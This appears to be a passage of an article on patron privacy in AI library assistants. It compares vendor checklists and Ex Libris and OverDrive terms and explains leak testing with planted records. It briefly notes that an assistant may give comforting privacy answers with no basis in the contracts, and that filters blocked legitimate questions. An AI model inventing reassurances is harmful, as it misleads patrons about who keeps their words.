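A request loses the protection the library promised when it reaches a company that may keep or use the data on looser terms. If the model provider keeps logs that the library's promise does not allow, this happens with the first message, so a warning has to appear before the patron types. A second warning belongs beside the button that reserves the book. It could read: "Reserving this e-book sends its title, your account and your email address to OverDrive, which keeps lending history under its own policy. OverDrive will email you when the book is ready."

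The same screen should offer her other ways to get the book. She could search the catalogue without signing in, call a librarian, or collect a printed copy without an email notice. However, the catalogue's supplier may keep her search terms, and a call may appear on a shared phone bill, so the library should describe what each option reveals and not label any of them "private".

If the patron asks whether her husband could find out, the software should insert a statement that the library has written from the map, because a model may generate a comforting answer with no basis in the contracts. The library can promise no more confidentiality than the least protective recipient provides. If four companies store nothing and one keeps logs for 30 days, the library has to tell her that a company may keep her words for 30 days. Testers should ask about privacy in dozens of ways, including indirect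 ones, to find out when the assistant departs from the approved text.

### Three checklists for library vendors

A library can base its contract terms on the American Library Association's *Library Privacy Guidelines for Vendors*. The guidelines date from 2015, and the association last revised them in January 2020, so they do not mention AI. They are still the most complete of three current checklists, covering data ownership, retention, audits, government requests, breaches, the sale of the vendor, and deletion from backups and logs.

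Unlike the older guidelines, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's AI guidance for schools and public libraries prohibits vendors from using patrons' data to train or improve their AI systems without explicit consent. Its sample policy also advises users not to enter personal or sensitive information into AI tools that the library provides. This is sensible for a general chatbot, but it makes patrons responsible for protecting their own information, even though they may have to describe their situation to get a useful answer.

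American Libraries' *5 Questions to Ask Your Vendors about AI* (2026) is the shortest of the three. Its third question is how the tool protects users' privacy, including whether the vendor retrains the tool on their data. The other four cover the tool's training content, its advantages over free tools, its ease of use and the vendor's long-term plans. A librarian who asked only these questions could buy an assistant without learning who else receives patrons' words or what happens to those words when the contract ends.

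Both the association and the Wisconsin department forbid vendors from sharing data with other companies without consent. Read literally, these rules prevent the assistant's vendor from sending a prompt to a model provider until someone has agreed. The association requires the user's consent, but Wisconsin doesn't specify whose consent is needed. Asking patrons to accept a list of named recipients before they type would satisfy both.

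### Ex Libris's research assistant

These lists can be checked against a real product, Primo Research Assistant, from Ex Libris, a library software company owned by Clarivate. It finds articles for academic research and doesn't reserve e-books, but like the public library's assistant, it passes a user's typed question to another company's model.

Ex Libris's *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* explains that a user normally has to sign in and can then type a question of up to 250 characters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini turns the question into a search with several variations. Ex Libris's index returns results, software chooses five sources from the top 30, and the model writes a summary from their abstracts.

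The table compares the checklists with Ex Libris's published terms and product pages. The terms come mainly from the company's February 2022 *Data Processing Addendum*, which customers can add to their contracts.

| Subject | American Library Association | Wisconsin | American Libraries | Ex Libris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Ask how the vendor shares data | No sharing without consent | Not covered | Subprocessor list on its website |
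| Data reduction | Only what a task needs | Advise users to leave out personal details | Ideally anonymous | Can send questions to an analytics company word for word |
| Training | Not covered | Only with explicit consent | Asks about it | Promises not to train language models on users' data |
| Flow-down | Subcontractors must protect data | Not covered | Not covered | Equivalent duties; Ex Libris stays liable |
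| Retention | Set periods, including for backups | Set periods | Tell users what the tool saves | Depends on the copy, up to five years |
| Legal demands | Court orders only; consult the library | Cites state confidentiality law | Not covered | No duty in the addendum to tell the library |
| New subcontractor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Advance notice; 30 days to object |
| Breach | Notice as soon as the vendor knows | Cites state law | Not covered | Notice "without undue delay" |
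| Contract end | Delete, including backups and logs | Delete permanently | Not covered | Delete within 120 days |

None of the three checklists covers a change of subcontractor, although this can affect who reads a patron's question. Ex Libris's addendum does, because it follows Article 28. The library can object within 30 days, and Ex Libris then has up to 60 days to find an alternative before the library may cancel the service. The addendum does not explicitly require Ex Libris to keep patrons' data from the new subcontractor in the meantime, so the library also needs to be able to switch the feature off.

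An American library may gain little from signing the addendum, because Ex Libris accepts a processor's duties only for personal data "covered by the GDPR" and only to the extent that law requires. The library should ask for the same terms in writing for all its patrons. The addendum also forbids a library to upload "special categories" of data, which include information about health or sexual orientation. Ex Libris wrote that rule before it released the assistant. A patron who types a question about her own illness could arguably put the library in breach of contract.

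### Where the question goes

Ex Libris reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, according to slides by Clarivate (2024). Librarians found evidence of this link in 2025, when the assistant refused to answer legitimate questions. Ex Libris blamed an AI filter, which belonged to Azure OpenAI, according to Winona State University. By late September, many of the searches that had failed were working.

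Clarivate explains that cloud hosts' filters cover broad subjects such as violence and self-harm. A question about an abusive husband might therefore get no answer. A library should try such questions before launch and show a librarian's phone number whenever the assistant refuses to answer. The library should also ask whether anyone keeps or reads the questions a filter flags.

In September 2024, Ex Libris' *Primo Research Assistant* stated that the language model did not store users' input "and" use it for other purposes, which could still allow the model to do one of the two. Clarivate's newer wording has "or", which rules out each separately. But it still refers to storage by the language model, and logs belong to the companies that run the model, so a contract should name Microsoft and OpenAI and rule out storage in their logs as well.

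The most serious gap is in the analytics. Ex Libris offers libraries usage statistics through Mixpanel, whose 2025 breach exposed data about users of OpenAI's developer site. Ex Libris' *Introduction to Mixpanel* states that Ex Libris shares no personal data with Mixpanel. But Ex Libris' *Mixpanel* lists the question typed into the research assistant among the data fields, and the software sends it "as is". The record also includes a hash of the signed-in user's ID, which Mixpanel cannot reverse.

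Like the value that Adobe substituted for users' IDs, the hash links a person's questions to the titles she requests. Her words may identify her if she mentions her name or describes her husband. Mixpanel keeps the data for five years, according to Ex Libris' *Frequently Asked Questions*, and stores it in the United States by default for customers outside the EU. A library that accurately repeats the promise that the language model stores nothing could still mislead patrons, because the analytics company keeps their exact words.

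These copies may also outlast the library's contract. The addendum's 120-day deadline applies to personal data on Ex Libris's service, and Ex Libris does not regard the Mixpanel records as personal data. A library can stop sending events to Mixpanel, but then it loses usage statistics for Primo's new interface. Ex Libris could solve this by counting questions without sending their text.

The most dangerous copy of this patron's questions may be the one in her own account. Ex Libris saves a user's last 200 research questions between sessions by default, so her husband can read them if he knows her library password. She can delete her history, and the library can turn off saving for everyone, which is the safer default.

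In a 2024 version of its privacy notice, Clarivate reserved the right to use de-identified data to improve its products, including through AI systems, and promised not to try to re-identify anyone. A user's question with no name attached might count as de-identified. The library's contract should therefore ban using the text of questions, with or without a name, for anything except answering them.

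### Libby's Inspire Me

OverDrive's AI feature in Libby collects less to begin with, because readers choose from preset answers or use titles they have saved. According to Android Authority, OverDrive says the feature receives only the titles a user chooses to share. Titles can still be revealing, as a saved list of books on abusive marriages suggests why someone wants them. But the model provider learns much less from a list without a name or account attached than it would from the patron's typed message.

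OverDrive promises in *Harnessing AI Responsibly* not to share personally identifiable information with external parties, "including AI systems". This promise is stronger than anything in Ex Libris's documents. OverDrive's *Libby's new discovery tool helps patrons explore their library's digital collection* (2025) says that patrons see an explanation of how the recommendations work and a link to a privacy statement when they first use the tool. This meets the requirement to inform patrons beforehand if the explanation names the recipients.

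Schirrmacher (2024) reported in *OverDrive and Libby Privacy Policy Update* that Libby also lets users opt out of nonessential analytics. The American Library Association sets a higher standard, under which such collection stays off until the user turns it on.

A company can change a promise on its web page without notice. OverDrive dates its AI commitments January 9, 2025, yet the page describes Inspire Me, which the company announced in August 2025. Either OverDrive edited the page without updating the date, or the date is wrong. A library that relies on such a promise should copy the wording into its contract.

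### Watching the traffic and planting records

Published documents describe what a vendor intends, so the library also has to check the data actually sent. A librarian can begin with a browser's developer tools, which list the messages the browser sends. Ex Libris's instructions are to press F12, open the Network tab, filter for "analytics", run a search and read the event's details.

Salo recommends the browser add-on uBlock Origin as a quick way to find trackers on a library's own site. But on the publisher Cengage's site, the add-on let through some domains that she considers trackers, so a clean result from a blocker is weaker evidence than a full list of the sites a page contacts.

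As with Adobe's e-book software, recording traffic shows only what leaves a machine the tester controls. Ex Libris forwards events to Mixpanel from its own servers, so that transfer does not appear in the browser's traffic. Each library that uses Mixpanel has its own project there, where staff can see new events almost immediately. Staff have no such view of what the model provider receives, so the contract should require the assistant's vendor to hand over everything it sends out for a set of test accounts.

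Where the library can't see whether patrons' questions are being sent to another company, it can test with a planted record. Staff create a fictitious patron and include an invented name in her question, such as "Find research on leaving an abusive husband, for Orla Tamberlane". If that sentence appears in the library's Mixpanel project, patrons' words are reaching the analytics company. The library then turns off the events that sent the question, asks again with a different invented name, and checks that the new name does not appear.

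The library can use email addresses to detect sharing that leaves no other trace. It gives each vendor a different address for the fictitious patron and uses that address nowhere else. If a bookseller's advertisement arrives at the address known only to the e-book vendor, the leak began with that vendor or one of its suppliers. Receiving no mail is much weaker evidence that the address wasn't shared, because a company can keep or analyze an address without writing to it.

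After the deletion deadline, an auditor can search the provider's logs, backups and development machines for "Orla Tamberlane". The contract should permit test accounts, since a vendor's terms may forbid false accounts. The library should not reveal which accounts are tests, because the vendor could then treat them more carefully than real patrons' accounts.

### How many test conversations are enough

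Suppose the assistant leaks in 1 percent of conversations. The chance that one test is clean is 0.99, and the chance that 299 independent tests are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times, or about 0.0495. The chance of seeing at least one leak is therefore:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

With 298 tests the chance falls just short of 95 percent. The number of tests rises steeply as the leak becomes rarer.

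| Share of conversations that leak | Independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing a leak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An assistant that leaked in 1 percent of conversations would fail a test of 299 conversations 95 percent of the time. Passing the test does not mean that the assistant has a 95 percent chance of being safe. An assistant with a slightly lower leak rate could also pass, and in a library with 10,000 conversations a year it could still expose nearly 100 of them.

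The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations. Suppose a tester writes 23 scripts and runs each 13 times, for 299 runs. This works well if leaks depend mostly on chance. But suppose one kind of question in a hundred always causes a leak, perhaps because the patron mentions a relative's medical condition, and the others never do. Repeating a script then adds nothing, so the tester has in effect run only 23 tests, and the chance of finding the leak drops to about 21 percent.

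Writing 299 different questions is therefore better than repeating a few. Reference librarians can supply realistic ones from experience, without copying any patron's words. The tester should add cases on sensitive subjects such as abuse, immigration and illness, and report them separately, because leaks about these subjects do more harm.

After a leak, the vendor must fix the fault and the tester must start a new set of 299 conversations. Repeating only the failed conversation would show that the vendor had fixed that case, but the fix might have caused leaks elsewhere. The library should also repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

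### When every company must comply

Testing the assistant covers only what it sends. The promise also depends on what each recipient does afterwards. Suppose each of the five companies has a 98 percent chance of meeting all its duties in a given year, and their failures are independent. The chance that all five comply is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The library would then break its promise about one year in ten, even though each supplier looks reliable on its own. To raise the combined figure to 98 percent, each company would need to comply about 99.6 percent of the time. The 98 percent is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often such companies meet these duties.

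The risks at these companies are also probably not independent. Two of the companies may run on the same cloud host, so a single breach could affect both. If the assistant's vendor forgets to arrange zero data retention, the model provider and the host may both store conversations. A single court order or change of law can affect several companies.

Shared causes make failures more likely to fall in the same year, which raises the chance of a year without any. If all five companies always failed together, the chance that they all complied would be 98 percent. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 90 percent, slightly below the figure for independent failures. The true figure lies between these limits if each company's 98 percent is right. But simultaneous failures are worse, because several copies of the patron's words may leak at once and the library can't count on one company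 to catch another's mistake.

Removing a company therefore makes the confidentiality promise more likely to be kept than slightly improving its contract does. Assuming recipients comply independently, cutting their number from five to three raises the chance that all comply to about 94 percent.

### What a small library can afford

A town library with four employees can't carry out all of this alone. If reading the tool calls from one test conversation takes two minutes, a set of 299 takes about ten hours, and the library has to repeat it after every significant change. Inspections cost more because, under its addendum, Ex Libris charges customers for any extra audit at a data centre, including its own staff's time. Ex Libris pays for a yearly outside security audit and shares the certificate, but a library can't tell from a security certificate whether patrons' questions go to an analytics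 company.

Sharing the work is the most practical answer. Thirty libraries that buy the same assistant through a consortium could each spend 20 minutes running ten test conversations, then share the results. They would have to use the same configuration, since one library's settings can create a leak that another's prevent. Salo advises libraries to agree on data questions for their consortium's negotiators to ask every vendor, and on license terms to strike out. She doesn't expect vendors to accept everything at once. CARLI, an academic consortium in Illinois, has already held a joint session on Ex Libris's product, which it left unrecorded so that librarians could speak openly (*Primo VE Research Assistant*).

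A consortium can also receive patrons' data. In one arrangement that Ex Libris offers, a consortium's administrator can view the Mixpanel data of every member library. If those data include the text of questions, consortium staff can read what patrons of all its libraries asked. The shared contract should limit the staff's access to totals.

Running a model on the library's or consortium's own server would remove the outside model provider, and perhaps the cloud host, but the catalogue's supplier and the e-book vendor would still receive data. The library would also have to secure the server, update the model and delete logs, which a small staff may do worse than a specialist company. A model small enough for modest hardware may produce poorer search terms, so the library would need to test its answers as well as its privacy.

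A larger institution can run the service for many users. Under the University of Michigan's *AI Helper Privacy Policy*, the university records a user's name, the tool, the time and the amount of text processed, which is enough to control costs, but does not collect prompts or answers. The policy refers users to a separate notice for the university's AI service behind the tool, so a library that copied the design would have to check that service too.

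For most small libraries, the best choice is an assistant with fewer tools. It could suggest books without a login, search the catalogue with words the patron has approved, and link to the ordinary page for each title. The patron would then reserve the e-book herself on OverDrive's site. OverDrive would still learn the title and her email address, but the model provider would have no account or address to attach to her question. Patrons could not reserve books inside the chat, but staff would have only one tool to test.
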